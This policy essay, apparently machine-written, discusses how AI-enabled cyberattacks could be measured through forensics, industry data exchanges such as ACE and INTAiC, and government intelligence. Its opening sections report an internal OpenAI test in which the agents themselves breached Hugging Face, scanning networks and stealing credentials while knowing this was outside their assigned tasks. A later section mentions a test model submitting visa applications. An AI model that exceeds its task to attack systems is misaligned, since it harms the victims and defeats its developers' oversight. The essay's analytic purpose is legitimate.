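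Even the victim's account relied partly on the attacker's records. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes a later timeline in which Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions by matching its own logs with those the agents had left on an outside server. Hugging Face retrieved the agents' logs while stopping the intrusion. If the attacker had cleaned up that server, the record would have been much less complete.

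The two companies connected their investigations almost by chance. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected its data. Two days later, an alert led OpenAI to unexpected activity by its own agents that seemed unrelated to Hugging Face. On July 20, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account at another company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response, and had also found the same account and the name of an OpenAI server.

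A scheme for matching victims' records to developers' records would need to include stolen credentials, account names and server names, because these let two organizations recognize the same attack. Mittelsteadt and colleagues give such easily changed details low priority in their proposed alerts.

Earlier, on June 27, a monitoring tool had flagged agents in the same type of test for scanning OpenAI's research network, but staff allowed the test to continue. OpenAI now acknowledges that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. The victim recognized the attack first, even though OpenAI had more complete records.

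METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, worked with Redwood Research on an outside review of the agents' behavior. The review drew on the agents' reasoning, which a victim's own logs would not contain. It showed that agents had joined the attack even though they recognized that it was outside their assigned tasks.

The incident is hard to classify because there was no outside attacker. A survey of victims would count it as an AI-enabled attack, while a study of criminals' use of AI would exclude it. It is also a poor guide to how often evidence from the victim's side will be matched with evidence from the attacker's side, because OpenAI had a security team investigating and a reason to cooperate. If a criminal had run an open-weight model, nobody would have come forward, and we might still not know which model was used.

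### Counting attacks that hide their use of AI

Much of the evidence in these cases came from mistakes, such as an open directory or an agent on someone else's server. Wehner expects forensics to get harder and notes that attackers could also fake the behavior that investigators look for. Mittelsteadt and colleagues add that agents may stay below the level of activity that sets off alarms and blend in with the legitimate agents that companies now run on their networks. Machine-speed activity will then be a weaker clue than it is today. Check Point has already noticed that the more capable attackers leave far fewer traces in open forums.

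Supporters of victim-side evidence can reply that measuring a trend doesn't require certainty about each case. Wehner himself notes that forensics can produce aggregate statistics on how common AI use is. Investigators could take a random sample of incidents each year, examine each one by the same method and report the share with signs of AI. They would misjudge some cases, but if they made the same kinds of errors at the same rate every year, the reported share would still rise when AI use rose.

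The reply is sound only if that last condition holds. Suppose investigators recognize 40% of AI-enabled attacks and wrongly flag 5% of the others. If AI plays a part in 20% of attacks, they will report it in 12%. If AI use doubles to 40% of attacks, they will report 19%, which understates the increase but gets the direction right. But if attackers also learn to hide their use of AI, and investigators recognize only 15% of AI-enabled attacks, they will report 9%, and AI use will appear to have fallen even though it doubled.

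Investigators also need to measure how well they recognize AI. One way would be to have AI agents, skilled people and ordinary scripts attack the same test networks, then give the logs to investigators who don't know which was which. Analysts could use the investigators' success rate to correct the yearly figures. Investigators could also test themselves on cases where the attacker's files turned up later, by judging from the victim's logs alone whether AI was used and comparing their answer with the files.

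Both checks would be imperfect, because attackers in a staged test may hide less carefully than real ones, and cases with recovered files overrepresent careless attackers. The sample would also be incomplete, since many victims never report an attack or investigate it closely. Measuring the error rate would still be far more useful than leaving it unknown, and public funders could support this work as part of the AI-specific forensics that Wehner calls on them to fund. The tests would have to be repeated with each generation of models, because a success rate measured on last year's agents may not hold for this year's.

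## The case for pooling private data in a shared exchange or index

Several companies can hold evidence of the same AI-enabled attack without any of them recognizing it. In the freight company example, the refused request for break-in code, the new account on a rented server and the clerk's sign-in were each unremarkable alone, and only someone who could connect them would see an attack.

Proposals to pool private data start from this premise, and the Hugging Face breach of July 2026 supports it. The United Nations' *Navigating the Challenges of AI in Cyberspace* is a transcript of a roundtable held on July 20, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the breach. Jim Reavis, head of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, told the diplomats there that the breach showed malicious attackers using AI agents. That was a reasonable reading of Hugging Face's account, but the next day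 OpenAI announced that the agents were its own and came from an internal test.

Reavis also mentioned a closed-door meeting that week where companies' security chiefs would compare what they knew about the breach. Security staff already pool a lot of information this way. Such meetings are quick to arrange and let people speak freely, but they don't produce records that anyone could later count.

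Two proposals would make pooling permanent. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) proposes an exchange that would share signals in near real time so members can catch attacks. The Paris Peace Forum has launched a network that will periodically combine its members' findings for policymakers.

### The Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange

Mittelsteadt and colleagues, who wrote the IAPS study, call their proposal the Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange, or ACE. It would be a global institution, led by industry, that deals only with malicious AI agents. It would have three functions:

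- **Collect.** The exchange would gather signals from its members and outside partners and look for patterns that no single company could see.
- **Communicate.** It would receive reports from governments and other institutions, issue alerts, and pass technical details to the organizations affected.
- **Act.** It would coordinate its members in stopping an operation. A cloud provider, for example, could shut down the computing jobs behind it. The IAPS study is about detection, so it leaves the details of this function to later research.

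The members would be the companies whose services attackers' agents run on. They would include both leading and smaller AI developers, because an attacker may use a weaker model for one step or hijack another company's agents. Cloud providers would add information that developers lack, such as signs that a customer is using a rented server to run an open-weight model for attacks. Mittelsteadt and colleagues concede that attacks run independently with open-source models would remain hard to observe under any scheme.

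CERTs and ISACs would supply information and distribute alerts, but they would not be members. CERTs are organized by country and ISACs by industry, while a single agent campaign may cross many countries and industries. ISACs also exist mainly to protect their own members, whereas the exchange would have a duty to protect the public.

Companies share more with partners they trust, but trust is harder to build across a wide membership. Mittelsteadt and colleagues suggest forming an inner group of the most important members. The financial sector's ISAC, which has members in more than 70 countries, created such a group for the largest firms, and that group has worked with US Cyber Command to disrupt attacks on the sector.

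The exchange could be one central body, a central body with regional or sectoral branches, or a set of independent national exchanges. A central body would have the widest coverage and analyze the data best, but it would face more legal and political obstacles, and a single failure could disable it. National exchanges would be easier to agree on but worse for tracking trends, because they might define attacks differently and count the same campaign several times.

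The authors prefer to have one or more governments fund the exchange, under a contract that commits it to serving the public. The United States is the most natural sponsor because it hosts many of the largest cloud companies and AI developers. But its funding for cybersecurity programs is uncertain, so they also suggest a trusted middle power or a group of countries. Membership fees would be more dependable, but organizations that could not pay them might lose access to the warnings.

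### Sensors at the providers' gateways

Mittelsteadt and colleagues think the exchange may need raw telemetry in near real time, because agents act too fast for weekly summaries to be useful. They propose placing sensors at members' API gateways, where customers' programs send requests to a hosted model. The sensors would monitor traffic, without changing it, for signs of an attacking agent, such as an unusual sequence of tools or a characteristic way of dividing a task among several agents. A central team would compare the results across companies.

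The alternative is a network of honeypots on members' platforms that reports to the same central team. This would avoid monitoring ordinary customers but would record only the agents that attack a decoy.

The hardest step is establishing that events on two platforms belong to the same operation. The proposal would start with agent IDs, which are lasting credentials that an agent presents and others can verify cryptographically. Attackers have a reason not to use them, so the exchange would also have to recognize agents by their behavior and trace work on different platforms to a common source. The proposal describes these as open research problems. Until they are solved, the exchange would probably depend on more ordinary clues, such as the server names and stolen credentials that connected OpenAI's investigation with Hugging Face's.

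### The Global Signal Exchange and CRISP

The proposal has two working models. Google launched the first, the Global Signal Exchange, in 2024 to pool signals about fraud and scams. It has grown from 40 million signals to more than 700 million, and about 60% of the signals it shares are new to the organizations that receive them.

The 60% figure is good evidence for pooling because it means the recipients had been missing most of what others could tell them. The Global Signal Exchange also shows that Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft are willing to build this kind of institution together. But the more than 17-fold growth in signals can't be used to measure fraud, since that growth also depends on how many organizations take part and how much they submit.

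Fraud signals are also easier to use. If one company reports the web address of a scam site, every other company can block it immediately. But a report that someone asked an AI model for a polite email about an invoice is of no use to the company receiving it until somebody links the request to a break-in. The Global Signal Exchange therefore shows that companies will exchange signals, but not that they can reconstruct a scattered attack from them.

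The electricity sector's ISAC runs the second model, CRISP, which is technically closer to what the exchange would need. Participating utilities install a device that automatically sends raw records of their network activity to a central team, which looks for threats to the whole sector. CRISP covers about 70% of the North American electricity market, so automatic sharing of raw data can work on a large scale.

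Achieving the same among AI providers would be harder. CRISP looks for attacks on the utilities that take part, so each utility gets protection in return for its data. Members of the new exchange would mostly share data to protect other people. Utilities also send network records, which reveal less than chatbot conversations.

Covering 70% of the market would also be less useful for an exchange of model providers than for CRISP, because attackers can choose a provider outside the exchange. Someone who wants to cut the power in a particular city has to attack the utility that serves it, whether or not that utility belongs to CRISP. If attackers learned which model providers had sensors, the exchange might cover 70% of the market but a much smaller share of the attacks.

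### The Frontier Model Forum

The leading AI developers already have their own channel in the Frontier Model Forum, whose members agreed in 2025 to exchange information about vulnerabilities in frontier models, threats to those models and capabilities of concern. The agreement covers attacks on AI models more clearly than attacks that criminals carry out using those models.

Mittelsteadt and colleagues have two objections to building on it. It admits only organizations able to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale, which they think excludes cloud platforms and other companies whose telemetry may be essential. It also divides its attention among AI security, biosecurity and AI policy, so it might never devote enough resources to malicious agents.

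The first objection is partly overstated, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft belong to the Frontier Model Forum as AI developers and also run the largest clouds. Their cloud divisions could contribute if the companies wanted them to. The membership rule still excludes smaller cloud companies and AI developers, which attackers may prefer if these companies are less closely monitored. It also excludes security vendors, but the proposed exchange would exclude them too, at least as full members.

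### INTAiC

The Paris Peace Forum launched its network, the Integrated Network for Trusted AI in Cyberspace (INTAiC), on July 8, two days before publishing the white paper (Paris Peace Forum, 2026). CyberScoop's *French nonprofit starts global intelligence and research hub for AI cyber threats* describes a quick-response coalition as one of the network's main goals. The white paper describes a more modest plan and rules out a real-time exchange. Under that plan, the network would produce a periodic synthesis of what members already publish or choose to contribute, and each member would keep control of its own data.

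The white paper lists five categories of data that the network could use. The last column of this table gives the organizations most likely to hold each kind:

| Data | Examples | What the Paris Peace Forum hopes to learn | Likely holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abuse of models | Trends in prompt injections, automated abuse and attempts to bypass safeguards | What attackers intend, before they reach a victim | AI developers |
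| Behavior during attacks | Malware altered by AI; speed and success of automated phishing; attack infrastructure set up by AI | Uplift | Security vendors, incident responders |
| Vulnerability forecasts | Daily estimates of which flaws attackers will exploit; time from patch to exploit | Which flaws to fix first | Mostly public sources |
| Underground markets | Sales of malicious models; prices of hacking tools and stolen access | How fast advanced tools reach low-level criminals | Threat intelligence companies |
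| Effects by sector | Anonymized incidents from ISACs; harm to hospitals, charities and local governments | The cost to society | ISACs, victims |

Vulnerability data would be the easiest to get because much of it is public, but like incident data from ISACs, it rarely shows whether AI was involved. The network therefore depends heavily on AI developers' records of model abuse.

It is not clear that the major AI developers take part in INTAiC. Ten organizations have experts contributing, and more are joining, according to the Paris Peace Forum's *INTAiC* page. The ten include Microsoft, the security companies Orange Cyberdefense and WithSecure, the consultancy Wavestone, the Cloud Security Alliance and the Cyber Threat Alliance, through which security companies share threat data. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are not among the ten. Google's threat intelligence group and the Frontier Model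 Forum did contribute to the white paper, but that is a much smaller commitment than supplying abuse data every year.

INTAiC's main product would be a yearly AI-Cyber Threat Index. The Paris Peace Forum wants the index to assess how effective AI misuse is, how much capability AI gives attackers and what harm it causes. All three are harder to measure than how often attackers use AI. The index would combine the members' own analyses under a shared method instead of tracking individual incidents. The white paper does not explain how that method would turn five very different kinds of data into one assessment.

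The Paris Peace Forum promised to present the first index at its annual meeting on November 10 and 11, 2026. A search in early December found no published copy, though the organizers may have presented it at the meeting without putting it online, so it is unclear what the first edition measures in practice and whose data it uses.

Even an imperfect index could help governments that have little evidence of their own. At the UN roundtable, the Paris Peace Forum's organizer argued that most countries had been left out of debates about AI and cybersecurity, and that many cannot follow the threat as it develops. They could all read a public index, though few could expect a major role in an exchange built around large AI and cloud companies.

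### Would an exchange produce statistics?

An exchange that could match records from different companies could avoid counting the same campaign more than once, an error that is likely to grow. Suppose there are 100 AI-enabled campaigns in a year, each using one AI provider. If every provider detects and reports all the campaigns on its service, the published counts add up to 100. If there are again 100 campaigns the next year, but each uses three providers, the counts add up to 300 and attacks appear to have tripled. An exchange that recognized the same campaign in three companies' records would count 100 in both years.

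INTAiC couldn't easily make this correction, because its members contribute analysis rather than data. They would have to share enough detail about each case for someone to notice the duplicates.

But an exchange built to stop attacks has no particular need to count them. None of the three functions that Mittelsteadt and colleagues describe includes publishing regular figures. Once an attack is over, analysts have good reason to move to the next one without recording how much of the work AI did. They would also change their detection rules whenever attackers changed tactics. That suits defense, but counts become hard to compare from year to year, since better rules find more attacks.

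The exchange would also have reasons for secrecy. Mittelsteadt and colleagues warn that a breach of its systems could show attackers what it can detect. Detailed statistics could reveal some of the same information, for example by showing that the exchange never found a certain kind of attack.

Political support may also favor fast alerts over measuring trends. Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* reports that participants in talks in Paris, including heads of government and leaders of major AI companies, backed faster sharing of alerts about serious incidents. An institution could share such alerts quickly and still not show the public whether attacks were increasing.

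A government that sponsored the exchange could require it by contract to publish statistics, such as the number of confirmed campaigns each year, along with the number of members and the volume of traffic it monitored. The exchange could also keep an old set of detection rules running alongside the current ones, solely for comparison. If the old rules found more attacks than the year before, improved rules would not explain the increase. A fall in their count would be harder to interpret, because the old rules would gradually miss more attacks as attackers changed their methods.

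### An index built from published reports

INTAiC is designed to inform the public, but much of its material may be reports that companies had already chosen to release. An index that treats Anthropic's selected cases as typical, for example, will exaggerate how capable attackers are. It will also rise if companies simply publish more reports.

The white paper shows how this can happen. Besides CrowdStrike's 89%, it cites an estimate from industry tracking that mentions of malicious AI tools on underground platforms grew about 200% between 2023 and 2024. A criminal who advertises the same tool on ten forums adds ten mentions, and complaints that a tool doesn't work add more. The figure may still reflect growing interest, but it doesn't show that criminals bought more tools or carried out more attacks with them.

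The best reply is that the five kinds of data have different weaknesses. If abuse of hosted models, prices in criminal markets and incidents at hospitals all show the same trend, that is more convincing than any one of them alone. But this is true only if the sources are reasonably independent. Security vendors all have a commercial interest in the threat, and they often write about the same events. For example, Gambit Security, Check Point and several news outlets have described the attacks on Mexican government bodies, so someone who combined their reports carelessly could count one case as several.

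The index would be more informative if contributors also supplied figures they don't normally publish, such as the number of cases they investigated. The white paper allows members to contribute unpublished material but doesn't require it. The Paris Peace Forum could at least state which organizations supplied each figure and recalculate the previous year's results for the same group, so that an increase caused by new members would not be mistaken for an increase in attacks.

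### Keeping customers' conversations private

Pooled data could include chat logs and models' reasoning, which may contain medical details, business secrets or anything else people type. Sensors at a gateway would process every customer's requests, nearly all of them innocent. A central store of such data would also be an attractive target for attackers.

Mittelsteadt and colleagues want research into the smallest set of signals that would still reveal attacks. They also suggest three techniques for analyzing companies' data without the companies handing it over in readable form. In federated analysis, each company runs the same analysis on its own records and sends only the results. Homomorphic encryption lets a central body run calculations on encrypted data it cannot read. In secure multi-party computation, several companies calculate a joint result without showing one another their inputs.

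A simple form of the last technique is enough to add up confidential counts. Suppose three AI developers want to publish the total number of accounts they banned for cyberattacks, but none wants to reveal its own number. Each splits its number into three random parts, keeps one and sends one to each of the others:

| | Part held by developer A | Part held by developer B | Part held by developer C | Accounts banned |
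|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's number | 12 | 30 | −2 | 40 |
| B's number | 9 | 6 | 10 | 25 |
| C's number | −4 | 11 | 3 | 10 |
| Sum | 17 | 47 | 11 | 75 |

Each developer then announces the sum of the parts it holds. The three sums add up to 75, the correct total, although A has seen only one meaningless part of B's number and one of C's. A can still subtract its own 40 and learn that the other two banned 35 accounts between them. With only two members, each would learn the other's exact number, so the method protects companies better in a larger group.

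The method gives a total but doesn't show whether two developers banned the same attacker. To find out, the developers would have to compare details such as server addresses. Related techniques can find exact matches between two lists without revealing the other entries, but they work less well for detecting agents that merely behave alike, which the exchange would often need to do. Public statistics therefore require much less private data than real-time detection, and companies that reject gateway sensors could still agree to publish joint totals.

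### Competition and free-riding

AI and cloud companies also have commercial reasons to hold back data. Mittelsteadt and colleagues mention the cost and effort of taking part, the possible loss of proprietary information, and damage to a company's reputation if shared data leaks. A company that looks hardest for misuse may report the most, and so appear to have the least safe product. Joint totals would help with this last problem because outsiders couldn't tell what each company had contributed.

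Hosting the exchange raises a similar difficulty. The Global Signal Exchange runs on Google's cloud, and Mittelsteadt and colleagues suggest that members of the new exchange could also supply computing power to keep costs down. But other members would then be storing sensitive customer records with a direct competitor. An independent host would cost more, but companies might trust it enough to send better data.

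Free-riding is harder to prevent because the exchange is meant to protect everyone. A company that contributes nothing would still benefit when the others stop an attack. Mittelsteadt and colleagues argue that a small, carefully chosen membership reduces free-riding, since members can see who is contributing. That may work among members, but it doesn't address companies that stay outside, and the exchange needs many of them to join to cover the whole chain of services. Mittelsteadt and colleagues also want a pilot project to study whether CRISP's cost-sharing agreements could be adapted. These could divide the expense more fairly among members, but they wouldn't give outsiders a reason to join.

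INTAiC asks companies for less, so they have less reason to refuse. It offers contributors combined findings, contact with other experts and a chance to speak to policymakers. Anyone can read a public index, but only contributors get access to policymakers. That access may attract companies that want to influence regulation, and they can get it by submitting reports they have already published. The network could therefore gain many members but little new data. It could require members to share some unpublished figures, but that might drive away the companies whose data it most needs.

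Liability protection could reduce the legal risk of sharing data, but it wouldn't make sharing worthwhile. The pilot that Mittelsteadt and colleagues recommend, with a few companies from different sectors, could help establish whether sharing is worthwhile. It should report how many of the shared signals were new to the recipients, as the Global Signal Exchange does, and how many attacks the companies could identify only by combining their records. If there were almost no such attacks, it would be hard to justify putting sensors on every customer's traffic.

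## The case for collection by governments and intelligence agencies

Governments have wider powers to collect data than members of a private exchange, who can pool only what they already hold and may not break into an attacker's computers to learn more. Intelligence agencies can get into a foreign hacking group's servers, police can seize a suspect's laptop, and regulators can require victims to report attacks. A few governments can also test new AI models before release.

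Combining these records could answer questions that no company can answer alone. In the freight company example, the criminals moved to an open-weight model on a rented server, where no AI developer could observe them. An intelligence agency with access to that server could read the prompts. The national CERT might have the victim's report, and government evaluators who had tested the same model would know roughly how much of the attack the model could carry out unaided. An analyst with all three could establish whether the group used AI, estimate how much it helped and describe the harm.

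Governments also have no product to sell, whereas much of the public evidence comes from companies that sell protection against attacks, or from AI developers whose reputations depend on what they report. Agencies have other interests, such as securing a larger budget or blaming a rival state, and a US count of AI-enabled attacks would presumably leave out US operations. But these interests differ from the companies', so an agency's figures would be a useful check on the companies' figures.

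### What signals intelligence can see

Signals intelligence comes from intercepted communications and from computers that an agency has secretly entered. For example, the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant reported in 2018 that Dutch intelligence officers had entered the network of the Russian espionage group Cozy Bear in 2014 and watched from there as it attacked the US State Department. The officers also had access to a security camera near the group's office, so they could see who came in.

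Anthropic links GTG-20006 to Midnight Blizzard, which is another name for Cozy Bear. Anthropic could see how GTG-20006's agents rebuilt their malware. An agency with the kind of access the Dutch had could also see who gave the orders, what the group did with stolen data and which models it ran on its own machines. It might even see the group try AI for a task and then go back to doing it by hand. Such failures are good evidence about uplift, but developers and victims rarely learn of them.

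Little of this reaches public trend data, because publishing a fact can reveal how an agency learned it. If Dutch intelligence had announced in 2014 what Cozy Bear was doing that week, the group would have started looking for an intruder in its network. Agencies therefore keep even unremarkable facts secret when the source is sensitive.

Intelligence agencies' targets are also a poor sample of attackers. Collection follows national priorities, so it probably covers foreign spies and large ransomware gangs much better than petty criminals. If an agency starts watching ten more groups because they use AI, the share of AI users among its targets will rise even though no group has changed its methods.

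### The published assessments

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, publishes some of the government's conclusions. Its 2024 report, *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, drew on classified intelligence as well as industry and academic sources. The NCSC judged that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of attacks over the next two years, and rated the likely uplift separately for capable states and less skilled criminals.

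On the scale British intelligence analysts use, "almost certain" means a probability of at least 95%, and "unlikely" means about 25 to 35%. In *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* (2025), the NCSC judged fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks unlikely before 2027. The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 was arguably such an attack, since nobody had told OpenAI's agents to carry it out. The forecast may still have been sound, because events with a 30% chance happen fairly often. Readers can't tell whether the NCSC had underestimated the models, because they can't see the evidence behind the forecast.

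The assessments also contain no counts, so a reader who compares the two learns that the NCSC expects more attacks but not how many it has seen.

Some of the clearest public figures from US agencies concern AI models rather than attackers. CAISI, which tests AI models for the government, found that one model from the Chinese company DeepSeek was 12 times as likely as leading US models to follow malicious instructions. Janet Egan and Michelle Nie of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, cite this result in a February 2026 Lawfare article. They also state that the US government has no systematic way to identify whether an attack resulted from new AI capabilities. If they are right, secrecy is only part of the problem, because agencies may have no count of such attacks to release.

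### What CNAS, RAND and CSIS propose

Egan and Nie want an AI Security Review Board to investigate major incidents and publish its findings. Their model is the Cyber Safety Review Board, which brought together officials and company experts from 2022 until the Trump administration dissolved it in early 2025. In its best-known investigation, that board traced a 2023 Chinese breach of Microsoft's cloud to a series of avoidable errors by the company. Microsoft said it was adopting all 16 recommendations. But the board's members were part-time, its budget was small, and it could not force anyone to hand over evidence. The proposed board would have full-time experts, dedicated funding and subpoena power.

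Subpoenas would help most when several organizations hold parts of the evidence. The board could demand prompts from an AI developer, payment records from a cloud host and logs from the victim, and then publish one account of the attack. But a subpoena can't recover deleted records. Egan and Nie cite an average of eight months for organizations to identify and contain a breach, while AI developers may delete unflagged prompts after 30 days. The board would therefore also need a way to order companies to preserve records early.

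Even a well-equipped board would produce few cases. The Cyber Safety Review Board completed three reviews in about three years. Thorough reviews can show how attackers used AI, and investigators could test their methods on them as known cases, but three are too few to establish a trend.

RAND's *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus* (Hodgson, Horton and Malone, 2025) proposes what officials should do while the exact capabilities and timing of AI-enabled operations are unknown. It offers guiding questions for decisions in seven areas, including law enforcement, finance, diplomacy and intelligence. It also recommends more wargames, more resilient infrastructure, careful use of AI in defense, and more AI expertise and access inside government. Expertise and access matter for monitoring too, because an agency that intercepts an attacker's files needs staff who can tell what a model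 contributed.

In *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another think tank, comes closest to proposing a public trend series. CISA would design a national system for tracking breaches, and a new federally funded research center would run the database, anonymize the reports, apply the same definitions throughout and publish trends every quarter. CSIS argues that it would be hard to learn much about how attacks are changing without classifying breaches consistently. It also expects breach data to be more useful when combined with intelligence, which can help identify attacks by states.

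This is a sensible division of labor, because a research center can keep its definitions fixed when agencies change their priorities. But the center would need to record AI involvement in a separate field, and some cases would need the kind of investigation Egan and Nie have in mind.

### The order of June 2, 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), creates several new channels between AI developers and the government:

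| Measure | Who leads | What the government gets | Does it record attacks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI cybersecurity clearinghouse | Treasury | Reports of software flaws | No |
| Classified benchmark | NSA director decides which models count as "covered frontier models" | Results of cyber capability tests | No |
| Voluntary early access | Treasury, NSA and CISA, among others | A covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it | No |
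| Priority for prosecuting AI-enabled hacking | Attorney General | Evidence in individual cases | Yes, but the order requires no count |

The National Security Agency (NSA)'s role in the benchmark is significant because it is the main US signals intelligence agency. It could compare what a new model can do with what it sees foreign groups doing, and notice when they start using a skill from the tests in real operations. Few organizations outside government could make that comparison. The order allows agencies to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so the public depends on officials' discretion. Governments can make their test results public, as the UK AI Security Institute does with many of its own. CSIS, which supports the 30-day review, wants it to be as transparent as possible.

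Early access is also voluntary, and the order rules out using these provisions to create a licensing requirement. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or the review is too short. These gaps would be in the government's knowledge of what models can do, and even a perfect review would not show who later misused a model.

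Prosecutions may add more to the public record than was intended in the order. Prosecutors often have to present evidence in court, and a seized laptop can contain an attacker's full conversations with a model. If the Justice Department published the number of hacking cases in which it had looked for AI involvement and the number in which it had found it, outsiders would have a small but well-documented data series. The series would cover only attackers whom the police can identify and charge.

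### Gold Eagle

The administration unveiled the clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, in July. According to the White House (2026), it was already receiving and prioritizing vulnerabilities, with support from CISA and the Pentagon. Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute helped build the platform that takes in reports. Government and industry engineers then confirm that a flaw is real, decide how urgent it is and work on a fix, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. Officials were still building a system to distribute the findings without leaks.

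Gold Eagle appears to track software vulnerabilities, not attacks. The order mentions only vulnerabilities, and so do the officials who described what the platform takes in. Some descriptions suggest that it also tracks attacks. CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* calls it a clearinghouse for sharing threat information, and the White House promises defenders "threat and remediation information".

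Gold Eagle could still help measure a trend. It presumably records when it receives each report of a flaw, and CISA's list shows which flaws attackers are known to have exploited. The government could use both to measure how often attackers were already exploiting a flaw when a defender's AI reported it, and how soon they began exploiting the others. If attackers became faster, AI might be the reason, though they could also be getting better at copying published exploits.

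Geller (2026) reports in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* that outside experts consider the government's promises overblown but think Gold Eagle could help organizations decide what to patch first. The program coordinates fixes but can't require them. SC Media (2026) notes in *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* that at launch the administration had not specified who would oversee daily operations, how it would protect sensitive data or how Gold Eagle would fit with CISA's existing programs.

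SC Media also reports that Anthropic, an expected participant, had committed to giving federal officials advance access to its threat intelligence. This access may be more useful for tracking attacks than the clearinghouse itself, because officials would not have to wait for Anthropic's public reports.

### The AI-ISAC and the Super Intelligence Force

The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had called for something closer to a monitoring body: the AI-ISAC, a center led by the Department of Homeland Security that would share information about AI security threats across critical infrastructure. Neither the June 2026 order nor the White House's announcement of Gold Eagle mentions it. Treasury leads the new clearinghouse, and Homeland Security has a supporting role. It is unclear whether the administration has dropped the AI-ISAC or only postponed it.

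A separate center may be unnecessary. Michael Daniel, who coordinated cyber policy in the Obama White House, told CyberScoop that phishing with AI may turn out to be just phishing, or may be different enough to need new ways of sharing information. If it is just phishing, existing ISACs could add AI involvement to their reports.

President Trump announced another body, the Super Intelligence Force, on October 4. Its mandate is to coordinate the federal government's engagement with infrastructure operators, AI companies and civil society (Geller, 2026, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. On October 15 the force adopted a charter that gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

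The force divides its work among its leaders. Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, run a working group on an accord that Trump signed with AI companies in September. Emil Michael, a defense undersecretary, is to build a system for AI companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards). The president's science advisers will write a report on AI risk, with cybersecurity and critical infrastructure as one of its three subjects.

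Michael's system could give the government its first regular supply of misuse data from several developers. The system's usefulness for tracking attacks depends on what companies must report. The force's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. A system designed around such incidents would record developers' accidents but might miss a criminal who used a model as it was sold.

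CISA's absence from the task force is a serious weakness. In *As the White House touts its AI task force*, Geller (2026) reports that public discussions of the force have left CISA out, and that experts expect this to hamper work with infrastructure operators. Leaving CISA out would also hamper monitoring, because CISA is responsible for processing victims' incident reports. Without CISA, the force would hear from AI developers about misuse but might not learn which companies the attackers had reached.

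In a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2026), Senators Maria Cantwell and Michael Rounds ask Clayton to involve CISA and write that the country lacks a coordinated national strategy on AI-enabled threats. They mention banks that have found AI agents in customers' accounts and sometimes can't tell whether the customer sent them. Such cases are hard to count because the bank knows that AI is involved but doesn't know whether there has been an attack. The senators ask for faster patching and a way to measure the time between finding a flaw and protecting against it, but they don't ask for a count of attacks.

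### The cryptography disclosures

Anthropic and OpenAI recently told the US government about a danger before they told the public. While testing unreleased models, each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on December 5, 2026, doesn't name the algorithms or give the methods. Three days earlier, the NSA had urged the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to newer standards, which the weaknesses don't affect. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (The Record, 2026) reports that the NCSC, after a briefing from the US government, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and saw no immediate threat.

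Supporters of government collection can point out that this went fairly well. Experts in two countries had the details, and network operators had instructions they could follow. Attackers did not get a method to copy, and it would have been reckless to risk giving them one by publishing everything at once.

But the governments learned of these weaknesses because two companies found them and chose to report them, not through their own collection. The secrecy also makes monitoring harder. If a criminal used one of these weaknesses next year, a victim's investigator who didn't know which algorithm had failed might well blame a stolen password. The case would then be missing from every public count of AI-enabled attacks, even if an intelligence agency had recognized it.

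### How much could an agency safely publish?

Agencies could contribute data on public trends without describing any operation. Suppose an agency follows 40 hacking groups. In the first year, ten of them use hosted models and two use open-weight ones. In the second year, six use hosted models and 16 use open-weight ones. Even if AI developers detected every group using their hosted models, they would see the number fall from ten to six, while the agency would see total AI use rise from 12 groups to 22.

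After a year's delay, the agency could publish only the share of groups using AI, which rose from 30% to 55%, without naming anyone. It would have to calculate both figures for the same 40 groups so that newly monitored groups didn't distort the comparison. The groups would not represent all attackers, but the figure would include the use of open-weight models, which developers' counts miss.

An agency might still refuse. Adversaries would learn from even a rounded percentage that the agency can observe how such groups work, and a group that suspected it was among the 40 might change its habits. A larger sample and a longer delay would reduce this risk. The choice also depends on how much officials value public statistics, and so far they have shown more interest in warnings and patches.

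### Money, staff and security

A trend series needs the same institution to ask the same questions for years, and recent US institutions have not lasted that long. The Cyber Safety Review Board existed for about three years. CISA has lost roughly a third of its workforce under Trump and has scaled back its help to infrastructure operators (McKay, *Who's Going to Protect America's Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?*, 2026). The agency is now rebuilding and has begun a yearlong review of its services (DiMolfetta, *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats*, 2026). The White House is reorganizing its cyber staff after a change of leadership (Federal News Network, *Treasury FinCEN systems latest to be hit by cyber incident*, 2026).

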